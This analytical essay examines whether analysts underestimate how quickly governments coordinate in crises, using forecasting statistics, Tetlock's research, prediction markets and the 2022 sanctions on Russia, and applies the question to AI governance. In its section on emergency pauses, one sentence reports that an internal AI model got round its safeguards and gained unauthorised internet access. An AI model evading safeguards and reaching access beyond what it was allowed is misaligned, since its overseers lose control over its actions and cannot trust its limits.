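# Whether analysts underestimate how fast states coordinate in a crisis, and what that implies for AI governance

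## The claim and its terms

Officials, scholars and reporters sometimes underestimate how far and how fast governments will act together in a crisis. In February 2022, with Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, a reporter asked whether the planned sanctions would remove Russia from SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging network that more than 11,000 banks use to send one another payment instructions (Stamegna and Boehm, *Russia's war on Ukraine*, 2022). Daleep Singh, who coordinated economic policy on national security questions for President Biden, answered at a briefing on 18 February that removing Russia from SWIFT would probably not be in "the initial rollout package" (White House, 2022). Eight days later, the leaders of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission promised to cut off "selected Russian banks" (European Commission, *Joint Statement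 on further restrictive economic measures*, 2022).

Some writers on artificial intelligence collect episodes like this one, usually including the 2020 lockdowns, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and export controls on advanced technology. They infer that today's pessimism about AI governance (the laws, agreements and institutions through which states control how companies build and use AI) may repeat an old mistake. As an example of that pessimism, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, calls binding and enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" under present conditions. Google's chief executive, by contrast, has argued that humanity becomes more likely to "rally" as the danger grows. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the situation get better once governments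 get more involved?* quotes his remark and rejects it as a plan.

### Analysts and their forecasts

The analysts in this debate are officials, scholars, journalists, and users of forecasting platforms. These platforms are websites where people assign probabilities to what will happen by a given date and are scored once the outcome is known. A forecast on record is a dated statement, made before the outcome, of what will happen or how likely it is. All four groups make such forecasts, but their quality varies widely.

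An official speaks partly to influence the outcome. Singh's government had spent months threatening Moscow with sanctions, so he had good reason to present the allies as united whatever he privately thought of their resolve. Journalists interpret what officials say. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Unlikely to Kick Russia Off SWIFT* (2022) took his remark as a sign that Washington doubted it could win over the European Union's 27 members, whose backing it would need for a cut-off. Scholars tend to write about obstacles and seldom give a date or a number, so "close to impossible" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in ten. Only the platforms reliably give a probability that can be checked later.

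Whether a forecast failed can also depend on its exact wording. Singh's forecast about SWIFT covered only the first package, and he said the administration would revise its judgement over time. The first large allied package came on 24 February, with the financial sanctions and export controls set out in the White House's *Joined by Allies and Partners, the United States Imposes Devastating Costs* (2022). The promise on SWIFT followed two days later, so his forecast was literally correct. People who took "not at first" to mean "not at all" were wrong, and anyone who counts forecasting failures from memory will probably include Singh's.

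### What counts as a crisis, and when it starts

A crisis is a sudden, widely visible event that does or threatens serious harm and leaves little time to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues use the political scientists' term "focusing events" for much the same thing: rare shocks that concentrate harm and hold public attention. In their account four things then shape the response:

- whether leaders frame the event as a shared threat or an isolated failure;
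- whether someone has the recognised authority to decide;
- whether legal mandates and international forums already exist;
- whether the main players' incentives line up well enough to make reforms stick.

The point about framing is sensible as a claim about politics, but it creates a problem for counting cases. If an event counts as a crisis only once governments treat it as one, the list leaves out neglected disasters and keeps the vigorous responses. Selecting cases by their outcome in this way distorts any rate computed from them. The definition therefore has to rest on the harm and its visibility, whatever governments did next. Some of the favourite examples fit this definition badly. Ozone loss built up over years, and the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China in 2022 without any single shock.

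The trigger is the dated event from which a response is timed, and even a war does not always have an obvious one. Singh told a White House (2022) briefing on 22 February that the invasion "has begun", after Russia recognised two breakaway regions and ordered troops into them. The full-scale assault came on the 24th. The allies announced the SWIFT measure four days after the earlier date and two days after the later one. Either count is defensible if the starting date is stated, and the counts below run from the 24th. Both counts leave out the preparation. On 18 February Singh said that the allies were already "converging on the final package" after months of coordination.

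### Three forms of coordination

"Coordination" covers arrangements that differ enormously in how much they demand of a government.

Parallel action means states adopt similar measures at about the same time, each on its own authority, with no agreement between them. In March 2020, one European government after another closed its schools and shops in this way. Parallel action can spread quickly partly because it requires no negotiation.

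A coalition measure is one that a group of allied governments adopts jointly, by executive decision under laws they already have. The SWIFT cut-off qualifies because ministers amended a 2014 regulation on Russia through the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022). Singh offered a looser standard at his 18 February briefing. He judged allied unity by whether governments shared the principles at stake, the resolve to impose severe costs and the willingness to help one another with the consequences, even if their actions did not match "to the letter". That standard is reasonable for diplomacy but too generous for measuring coordination, since almost any set of sanctions by friendly governments would meet it.

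A binding agreement is a negotiated text that creates legal duties for the states that join it. After the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, states agreed on nuclear safety conventions. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, Cold War tensions had previously blocked these conventions. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to host the talks.

Plenty of collective activity falls short of all three. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Dutch government published a call by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. The call shows how many leaders were willing to ask for rules, but it imposed none.

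### Four moments at which to stop the clock

Speed also depends on what the clock is timing. The SWIFT decision gives a date for three of the four possible moments:

- Announcement, when governments say what they will do: the leaders' joint statement on 26 February, two days after the assault began.
- Legal force, when the measure becomes law: 2 March, day six, when the EU published the list of seven banks.
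- Implementation, when the people who must carry it out do so: 12 March, day sixteen. The European Commission's *Ukraine* (2022), a press release, explains the gap as a short transition for SWIFT and other operators.
- Enforcement, when authorities look for evasion and act against it: in the same February statement the leaders promised a transatlantic task force to find and freeze the assets of people under sanctions. This work has a beginning but no natural end date.

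Governments announced in February 2022 that some Russian banks would be cut off from SWIFT, but the legal measure came after the end of the month. A forecast that "no Russian bank will lose SWIFT by the end of February" would therefore have been wrong if judged by the announcement but right if judged by the law. Treaties can take years to go from signature to entry into force, because enough governments must first ratify them. Much of the impression that some crises "went fast" comes from comparing the date of a press conference in one case with the date an inspection regime was working in another, which is not a like-for-like comparison of speed.

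### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the inference from past crises to AI runs as follows.

1. In the well-known cases, forecasts on record were too low or too late.
2. Those cases are representative.
3. The error has a lasting cause.
4. AI governance shares that cause, and it shares the conditions that made speed possible.

Therefore analysts should raise their forecasts of rapid AI governance.

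The first premise can be checked against the record by finding the statements, confirming their dates and seeing what they predicted. Selection on the outcome distorts the evidence for the second, because people remember the crises that surprised them. The third is needed because a run of misses might be bad luck, or a fault that forecasters have since corrected, and an error is worth adjusting for only if its cause persists.

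The fourth premise combines two claims, that analysts underestimate how fast states coordinate in a crisis and that they make the same mistake about AI. People who accept one sometimes assume the other follows. Even if analysts habitually underestimate allied sanctions because they forget how much finance ministries can do under existing law, they could still be right about AI if AI measures require something allies cannot supply by themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues think the main obstacles are of this kind. In their view, the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by international agreement when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes.

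There is also a question of which forecast the conclusion is about. Leaving aside the chance that governments move quickly without any crisis, the probability of rapid AI governance over some period is roughly

P(rapid governance) = P(crisis) × P(rapid response, given a crisis).

Past emergencies are evidence only about how likely governments are to respond quickly once a crisis comes. If, for illustration, there is a 20% chance of a serious AI crisis within the period and a 10% chance that governments respond quickly to it, the chance of both is 2%. Someone persuaded by the historical cases might raise the 10% to 40%, but the chance of both would still be only 8%. So a person can believe that analysts badly underestimate crisis responses and still think rapid AI governance unlikely.

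Some pessimists therefore disagree with the argument less than they seem to. Wilkinson and colleagues think agreement is very unlikely as things stand but distinctly more likely in a crisis, because a disaster could speed up decisions and weaken vetoes. They want governments to have draft treaties ready in case one happens.

### Compute restrictions and emergency pauses

Two kinds of measure come up most often when people imagine governments acting quickly on AI.

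Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI systems. Training is the stage in which a developer builds a model by adjusting it using enormous quantities of data. For the most advanced models, this takes huge numbers of chips running for long periods. Chips are physical goods with makers, sellers and shipping papers, which gives governments a way to regulate compute. A compute restriction is a legal limit on who may buy, own or use large amounts of compute, or on how much a training run may use.

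The United States already uses the first sort. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how the Commerce Department privately sends an American exporter an "is-informed" letter, saying it now needs a licence to deal with a particular customer. Commerce has done this fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing broader public rules. Under a limit of the second sort, a developer planning a training run above a set number of calculations would have to get permission or would not be allowed to start.

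An emergency pause is a temporary halt, ordered or agreed at short notice, to training or releasing the most capable AI systems. Grace (2022) was still arguing in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the idea deserved consideration. Four years later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the industry had to slow down.

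Companies have since paused work voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, and that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. The firms can reverse these decisions. Amodei has also asked for a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build its successor, and suggested that the government be able to block training or releases. Axios reported the proposal on 2 December and noted that earlier appeals had produced no new law, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

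The closest a government has come to ordering a pause was in June 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, and on 12 June the company switched the models off for everybody. The government acted quickly, most likely under a 2018 export-control statute, according to Just Security. But the order stopped people from using finished models without restricting training, and the United States acted alone. President Macron of France called the move "strictly nationalist", the trade publication Capacity reported.

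CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes an international pause as major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, stopping development at the same time under rules that everyone could check. Diplomats call this checking verification, the means by which one state satisfies itself that another is keeping an agreement. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

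### What to ask of each case

We can compare crises as different as a war and a hole in the ozone layer by asking the same four questions about each. What did analysts forecast beforehand, in what words and on what date? What was the trigger? What did governments then do, in which of the three forms, and when did they reach each of the four moments? Did the coordination last?

People who favor fast action tend to overlook how long the measures last. Governments set up the Financial Stability Board after the 2007–08 crash to monitor the world's banks and markets, and it is still operating nearly twenty years later. US controls on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days, and Fortune (2026) reported that they were lifted at the end of June.

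## How a forecasting bias is measured, and what the records show

Measuring a forecasting bias requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes, including cases in which governments did very little. A list of occasions on which governments surprised people cannot show that the earlier forecasts were too low, because events correctly given a 20% chance still happen about one time in five.

### Calibration, base rate and signed error

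A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined class of similar cases. If governments responded jointly and fast in 20 of 100 crises, the base rate of a fast response is 20%. The rate depends on which cases the class includes. Adding 100 minor incidents that nobody expected governments to act on would lower it to about 10%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, a researcher gathers every forecast of 20% and sees whether about a fifth of those events happened, then does the same for each other probability. A forecaster who answers "20%" to every question in a class with a 20% base rate is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are not useful because they do not show which crises are more likely to bring governments together. Researchers therefore also score discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events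 that go on to happen. The Brier score measures both together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, so it is positive when the forecast was too low and negative when it was too high. A forecast of 20% has an error of +80 points if the event happens and −20 points if it does not. The average signed error over many cases shows whether a forecaster tends to forecast too low or too high.

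The average signed error can hide large errors, though, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to fifty crises and 0% to another fifty, and ten fast responses occur in each group. The average forecast and the true rate are both 20%, so the average signed error is zero, even though the forecasts were 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second.

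### A hundred crises

If forecasters put the chance of a fast joint response at 20% before each of 100 crises, and 20 such responses occur, their forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

| Crises | Number | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast joint response | 20 | 20% | 100% | +80 points |
| No fast joint response | 80 | 20% | 0% | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

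A writer who collects cases in which experts underestimated governments will draw all of them from the first row, where the joint response came. Each case and quotation will be real, and each forecast will look 80 points too low. The other 80 crises rarely get written up, because it isn't news when a joint response that experts doubted fails to happen. Adding cases does not correct this, because they all come from the same row.

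Even better forecasters would seem to underestimate coordination if they were judged only on crises in which states responded. Suppose they learn to tell which crises are more likely to produce a response, and give 50% to a group of 20 in which ten responses occur and 12.5% to a group of 80 in which another ten occur. Their calibration is still perfect and their discrimination has improved. But their average forecast for the 20 successes is now 31%, so on a list of successes they still look 69 points too low. Calibrated forecasters would show no gap only if they knew every outcome in advance.

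Judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes can make a biased forecaster look better than an accurate one, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with a simulation of 10,000 cases. An ideal forecaster knew everything about each case that anyone could know in advance. An "extremist" added a large constant to the ideal forecast, so its own forecast was nearly always far too high. Across all the cases, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among only the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16.

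This reversal depends on how predictable the events are. When advance information nearly determines the outcome, the ideal forecaster scores best even on the extreme cases. Joint action by governments is probably less predictable than that, because it depends on a few leaders' decisions over a few days.

This way of scoring forecasts also rewards exaggeration, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out. People who expect an evaluation only after a catastrophe benefit from exaggerating the chance of one, since nobody checks the forecast when nothing happens. Forecasters who understate a risk can be prosecuted. Six Italian scientists were sentenced to prison in 2012 after failing to warn of the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, but were cleared in an appeal process that ended in 2015.

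Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by the forecast, never by the outcome. For the claim about crises, that means finding every crisis in which forecasters put the chance of a fast response at about 20%, whatever governments then did, and counting how many had a fast response.

### How many crises it takes

Now suppose the bias is real. Forecasters say 20% and the true rate is 35%. The number of crises needed to tell those two rates apart is roughly

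n ≈ [1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.35 × 0.65)]² ÷ (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 62.

The two square roots measure how much the number of fast responses would vary by chance under each rate. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a bias that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The test therefore needs about 60 crises. A true rate of 20% would then produce about 12 fast responses and a rate of 35% about 21, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance.

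Ten crises are far too few to show whether forecasters are biased. If they correctly put the chance of a fast response at 20%, four or more of the ten crises will still get one about 12% of the time. About 16 crises would be enough to detect a very large bias, such as a true rate of 50%.

These crises have to be independent, and the usual examples provide few independent observations. American, British, European and Japanese sanctions on Russia in early 2022 count as one observation, because the same invasion prompted them all and the governments were talking to one another. The dozens of national lockdowns in March 2020 are likewise much closer to one observation than to dozens. The four usual cases therefore supply at most four data points, and people picked them because of how they turned out.

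### Misremembered forecasts and vague ones

Even a fair sample of crises is useless if the forecasts are recorded inaccurately, and memory is a poor source for them. Hindsight bias is the tendency to misremember earlier expectations once the outcome is known. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, reports that the experts Tetlock studied remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate. Someone who believed in February 2022 that the allies would act is therefore liable to remember the doubters as more dismissive than they were.

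The same experts excused their misses by saying that they had been right about the event but wrong about the timing, that an outside shock had intervened, or that their forecast had almost come true. Any of these excuses can be valid, but someone who accepts them only from their own side will end up with a lopsided record.

Vague language causes a different problem. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, and wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

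Friedman and colleagues then measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are vague. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, and rounded them into the broad bands that ordinary phrases imply, such as the seven levels of likelihood in American intelligence guidelines. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the volunteers' finer distinctions had carried information.

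The more serious problem with vague forecasts is that nobody can score them, so they can't be used to test the claim about crises. For example, Wilkinson and colleagues describe binding coordination on AI as "close to impossible", which can't count as evidence of bias in either direction.

### Tetlock's experts and the pull of change

When forecasts have been scored properly, the most common finding contradicts the claim that analysts underestimate how fast states coordinate in a crisis. Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for twenty years, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Together they made roughly 28,000 predictions, according to Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*. Tetlock scored the answers on both calibration and discrimination, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

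LeCompte reports that the experts overestimated the probability of change from the status quo, and did so more than educated people answering outside their own fields. The experts were also overconfident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events to which they gave a 90% probability happened about 70% of the time. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward forecast more accurately than the experts did.

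Tetlock sorted his forecasters into hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs explain everything by one big idea, such as free markets, socialism or environmental collapse. Foxes draw on many ideas and distrust all of them a little. Both groups predicted too much change, but hedgehogs did so more, which was the main reason they forecast worse. Foxes barely beat the rule "always predict no change".

A fast joint response by governments is a change, so one would guess from this record that experts' forecasts of such responses are too high. That guess is uncertain for two reasons. First, "no change" is a clear and usually safe forecast in ordinary times, but after a trigger it is much less clear what counts as the status quo, because the old trend has just broken. Second, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. His remark would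 suggest that forecasts are too high for responses like the sanctions and the lockdowns, which governments imposed within days or weeks, but too low for a treaty regime that tightens over decades.

Vivid stories make the short-term error worse. Tetlock found that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stay the same. Surprisingly, foxes were more susceptible than hedgehogs. A detailed account of how allied ministers might agree overnight is likely to make such an agreement seem more probable than it is.

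Officials do no better than professors on this kind of test, and possibly worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) draws on 63,130 judgments collected between 2015 and 2023 from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials, most of them students at defence colleges in the United States, Canada and Europe. When they said 90%, they were right 58% of the time. They were especially prone to false positives, putting too much faith in statements that turned out to be untrue, and Friedman suggests that the same habit may lead officials to overrate changes to the status quo. These were survey answers given quickly in class, and two minutes of training improved them noticeably. In formal intelligence work, by contrast, a study Friedman cites of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts found that they were not confident enough.

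Overconfidence and overprediction are easily confused. An overconfident person says 90% when 70% would be right, but may also say 2% when 15% would be right. Overconfidence at the low end would therefore produce the alleged error of underestimating how fast states coordinate. Whether it does depends on whether forecasters lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions about government responses. Tetlock's and Friedman's data suggest that forecasters lean towards "yes" on questions in general.

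### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock also asked some forecasters to make much longer-range predictions, and the periods they covered have now ended. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged which states' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

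The same people's forecasts were too high on nuclear weapons and slightly too low on borders, though neither bias was large. Over 25 years, five of the 42 nuclear questions came out "yes" (India once, Pakistan and North Korea in both rounds), a base rate of 12%, and the average forecast was about 6 points too high. Specialists in proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, overestimated by less, about 4 points. The border forecasts were too low by 3 points at both five and 25 years, against a 25-year base rate of 23%.

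These data also show the hundred-crises trap with real forecasters. Across all the countries, forecasters overestimated proliferation. But for the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years, non-specialists had given an average probability of 52% and specialists 72%. Anyone who looked only at India, Pakistan and North Korea would therefore conclude that forecasters underestimate proliferation by 28 to 48 points.

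A single nuclear attack could also have reversed the ranking of forecasters. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No such attack came, and the specialists scored better. Had there been one, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues conclude more generally that a rare shock will make the best forecasters lose their lead whenever they had thought it less likely than everyone else did.

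The study is small, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, and they concede that they were asking "easy questions in a placid period of history". Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the organisers told them to write zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, which may explain part of the shortfall on borders. Participants spent roughly a minute on each country.

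Officials have also made forecasts about proliferation, and the most famous was much too high. President Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By that year, at most seven states had built or tested a nuclear explosive. Friedman summarises more systematic work by Nicholas Miller, who checked 199 judgments about proliferation from US intelligence estimates and found the early ones quite overconfident and the later ones better. Overconfident means too certain, which does not by itself show that the estimates were too high.

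Kennedy's missed forecast can be read as support for the claim that analysts underestimate cooperation. He was warning of what would happen unless diplomacy succeeded, and he wanted a ban on nuclear tests. By July 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a partial test ban and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. If those agreements are a large part of why so few states built the bomb, then his forecast also underestimated the collective response to the danger. But alliances, cost and a lack of interest in the bomb also held states back, so the forecast is weak evidence of underestimated cooperation. It is no evidence that analysts underestimate the speed of cooperation, because the response took years.

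### What prices on prediction markets are worth

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if an event happens. Observers read a price of 20 cents on a one-dollar contract as a 20% probability. The prices are dated, which avoids hindsight bias, and the contracts have written terms, which leave less room for vague wording, although some terms are still ambiguous. Markets also produce very large samples.

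Manifold is a play-money prediction market where any user can write a question. In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a blogger collected its settled yes-or-no questions and found that about 36% had resolved "yes". Prices were on average about 8 points too high three days after a question opened, about 6 points too high halfway through its life, and about 1 point too high three days before it closed. Questions labelled "wars" and "geopolitics" resolved "yes" only 21% of the time. Manifold traders also seem to overestimate how often events will happen.

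That 8-point figure is only suggestive. The blogger had excluded every question that settled within a week of opening, which matters for a report on fast responses. A question of the form "will this happen by June?" usually settles early only if the thing happens, so the filter would tend to remove quick successes and leave slow failures, making early prices look higher than they should. A commenter pointed out the general problem that nobody can know on the day of a forecast how soon the question will settle. The blogger accepted the criticism and promised to take the post down. About 6,000 questions on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which came out "yes", had also pulled the average towards overprediction.

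A much larger analysis covers the real-money exchanges Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts. For each subject and each length of time before closing, Le estimated a slope, b, that describes how prices relate to what happened. A slope of 1 means that the prices are good probabilities. A slope above 1 means that they sit too close to 50%, so that likely events happen more often than their prices imply and unlikely events happen less often. Le converts a price p into a corrected probability p* with the formula

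p* = pᵇ ÷ (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ).

Politics was the outlier, with a slope of 1.83 on Kalshi for trades between two days and a month before closing and an average slope of 1.31 on Polymarket. Le gives the example of a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before closing, which corresponds to a probability of about 83%.

The claim about crises concerns responses that people thought unlikely. With Kalshi's slope, a political event priced at 10% has a corrected probability of about 2%, and one priced at 20% about 7%. With Polymarket's slope, the figures are about 5% and 14%. So a trader who saw a fast allied response priced at 10% or 20% would have reason to estimate a lower probability. If forecasters habitually underrated such events, low-priced political contracts should pay out more often than their prices imply, but on the whole they pay out less often.

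Le suspects that prices stay near the middle because committed partisans on both sides place large bets that cancel each other. If so, the pattern may not extend to questions on which few people have strong loyalties, such as whether a group of finance ministers will act by Friday. Le's politics category includes many election contracts. Contracts about the Trump administration, probably the closest in the data to questions about what a government will do, had slopes from 0.54 to 1.64, depending on the time left. At a slope of 0.54 the correction reverses, and an event priced at 10% would have a probability of about 23%.

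The conversion also uses only the slope and leaves out any general lean towards "yes" or "no", which Le estimates separately. The millions of trades cover far fewer events, because the political record on Kalshi comes from 6,609 contracts, many of them about the same few elections.

### Forecasts made after a crisis has begun

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary times. Tetlock's experts answered questions about economies, leaders and policies over two decades that were mostly uneventful for most countries. Tetlock and colleagues chose the topics of the nuclear and border forecasts because they change slowly. Traders on Manifold and Kalshi bet mostly on sport, elections, prices and one another's personal goals.

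Forecasters can overpredict change in ordinary times and still underpredict it in a crisis. Imagine 1,000 questions about joint government action, 900 from quiet periods and 100 from crises. In the quiet periods, forecasters say 10% and the action happens 5% of the time. In the crises, they say 20% and it happens 35% of the time. Across all 1,000 questions, the average forecast is 11% and the action happens 8% of the time, so the forecasts are 3 points too high overall, even though the crisis forecasts are 15 points too low.

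None of the studies above separates out forecasts of government action made after a crisis had begun, so none measures the quantity the claim is about, the chance of a rapid response given a crisis. Measuring it would require a list of crises chosen by how much harm they did, including neglected disasters, and for each one the probability that forecasters gave, around the date of the trigger, to a specific joint measure by a specific day. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a question on Russia and SWIFT that would supply one of the 60 or so entries required. At two or three independent crises a year, gathering the rest from scratch would take more than twenty years.

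## Financial sanctions on Russia in 2022

Within four days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the allies had promised to cut some Russian banks off from SWIFT and had blocked the foreign reserves of Russia's central bank. Reserves are the foreign currency, bonds and gold that a country keeps to support its own money. Both decisions surprised sanctions specialists. If analysts do underestimate how fast states coordinate, this case should show it.

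### What people predicted about SWIFT

The plainest prediction that the allies would leave SWIFT alone came from Reuters on 11 February. *SWIFT off Russia sanctions list, state banks likely target* (Shalal, 2022) reported that American and European officials were finalising a package aimed at Russia's biggest banks, its access to technology and its oligarchs. Three people familiar with the talks told Shalal that nobody was actively considering a SWIFT ban on all of Russia, because European governments had objected. European banks feared that a ban would stop Russian borrowers from repaying billions of dollars in loans.

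Anyone who read only the headline would have been wrong two weeks later, but the forecast by Shalal's sources was correct as worded. They were talking about a complete ban, which the allies never imposed. The EU's first list named seven banks and left out Sberbank, Russia's largest, which handled many of the payments for Russian energy. Singh's forecast a week later was also correct as worded.

President Biden came closest to a mistaken forecast, though he was describing the present. On the day of the invasion, he told reporters that a SWIFT ban was "always an option" but that the rest of Europe did not want it "right now", according to Mattingly in *Inside the months of work that allowed the US and its allies*. Two days later, Europe supported a ban for at least some banks.

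The missing piece is a number. Metaculus' *If Russia invades Ukraine, will the United States cut Russian banks off* (2022) opened on 11 February, the same day as the Reuters report, and asked about a cut-off before 2023. The crowd of 414 forecasters finished at 99%, but that figure dates from after the decision. The crowd also received a "baseline score" of almost exactly zero, which is easy to misread as a forecast of 50%. When the answer turns out to be "yes", the score for a forecast p is

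100 × log₂(p ÷ 0.5),

averaged over time. A forecast of 50% scores 0, one of 99% scores about +99, and one of 10% scores about −232. A crowd that said 50% throughout would average zero. So would a crowd that said 10% for the first three-tenths of the period and 99% for the rest. The score can't tell apart a crowd that was undecided from one that badly underestimated the allies and then read the news.

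A proper list of crises could include this question only if it used the daily probabilities from before 24 February, and even those would need careful interpretation. The deadline was more than ten months away, so a high probability would be weak evidence that forecasters expected fast action. The question also asked whether the United States would impose the cutoff, although the EU had the legal power to do so.

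The other forecasting question people might cite is no use as a prior forecast. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, Kinnaj (2022) asked in *Between 27 February 2022 and 27 August 2022, will Russia be restricted* whether Russia would lose some or all of its access to SWIFT. The question opened at 17:30 UTC on 26 February, two days after the invasion and the same day the leaders announced their decision. Its background text already mentioned that governments were considering the step, and the crowd's final forecast of 100% reflects news of the decision. The question also suffers from selection on the outcome, because a site is likely to ask about a measure once it looks possible.

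### From the invasion to the freeze

The reserves went from an idea to a legal ban in less than a week.

- **22 February.** After Russia recognised the two breakaway regions, the US Treasury restricted dealings in Russian government debt, with effect from 1 March, as the Federal Register (2022) records. Germany halted Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia.
- **24 February, day zero.** Biden announced sanctions on Russia's two biggest state banks but left out SWIFT, on which the allies were divided, Vanian (2022) reported. Within hours of the assault Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sent Washington a written plan to sanction the central bank, according to the Financial Times' *The new era of financial warfare* (2022). Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, pressed the same idea at an emergency EU summit that night.
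- **25 February, day one.** The United States, Britain and the EU imposed personal sanctions on President Putin and his foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov.
- **26 February, day two.** The US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, was still reviewing the details. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, asked Draghi to settle them with Yellen directly. The leaders announced the plan that evening.
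- **27 February, day three.** Japan joined the SWIFT measure, Axios' *Western allies agree to expel some Russian banks from SWIFT payments system* (2022) reported. Russia's central bank was trying to move its money.
- **28 February, day four.** The EU banned transactions with the central bank, and the US Treasury followed before American markets opened. British officials had worked through the weekend to be ready by 7am.

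Governments announced the freeze and the SWIFT measure together on day two. The freeze had legal force on day four and took effect at once, while the SWIFT measure had legal force on day six and took effect on day sixteen. The freeze was also faster than parts of the package that the allies had prepared in advance. Firms had until 26 March to comply with two directives on dealings with certain Russian banks and companies, which the Treasury had issued on 24 February.

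Officials had to move quickly because the leaders had announced the freeze on a Saturday, before anyone had written the law, and this warned Russia. On a White House press call that night, the speaker said officials were still working out the measure's legal form and which banks would be cut off from SWIFT (*Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official*, 2022). They had until Monday morning, when markets would open and Russia could start selling its reserves.

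No legislature had to vote on the measures. The U.S. Treasury issued its order under an existing executive order, according to its *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022). Congress had been trying to pass its own sanctions since January, but that effort collapsed in partisan disagreement over their timing and scale, Mattingly reported.

### How a reserve freeze works

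Apart from gold, most of a central bank's reserves are deposits at foreign banks and bonds that foreign institutions hold on its behalf. When the rouble falls, Russia's central bank can push its price back up by buying roubles with dollars or euros, but each trade needs a bank on the other side. In February 2022 the allies forbade their banks to take part in these trades, so Russia still owned the assets but could not spend them.

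The sanctions had an immediate effect. On 28 February the rouble fell by more than 30%, and the central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on New Economic Restrictive Measures* (2022). After the annexation of Crimea in 2014, the bank had been able to spend $130 billion supporting the currency, according to Fortune (2022).

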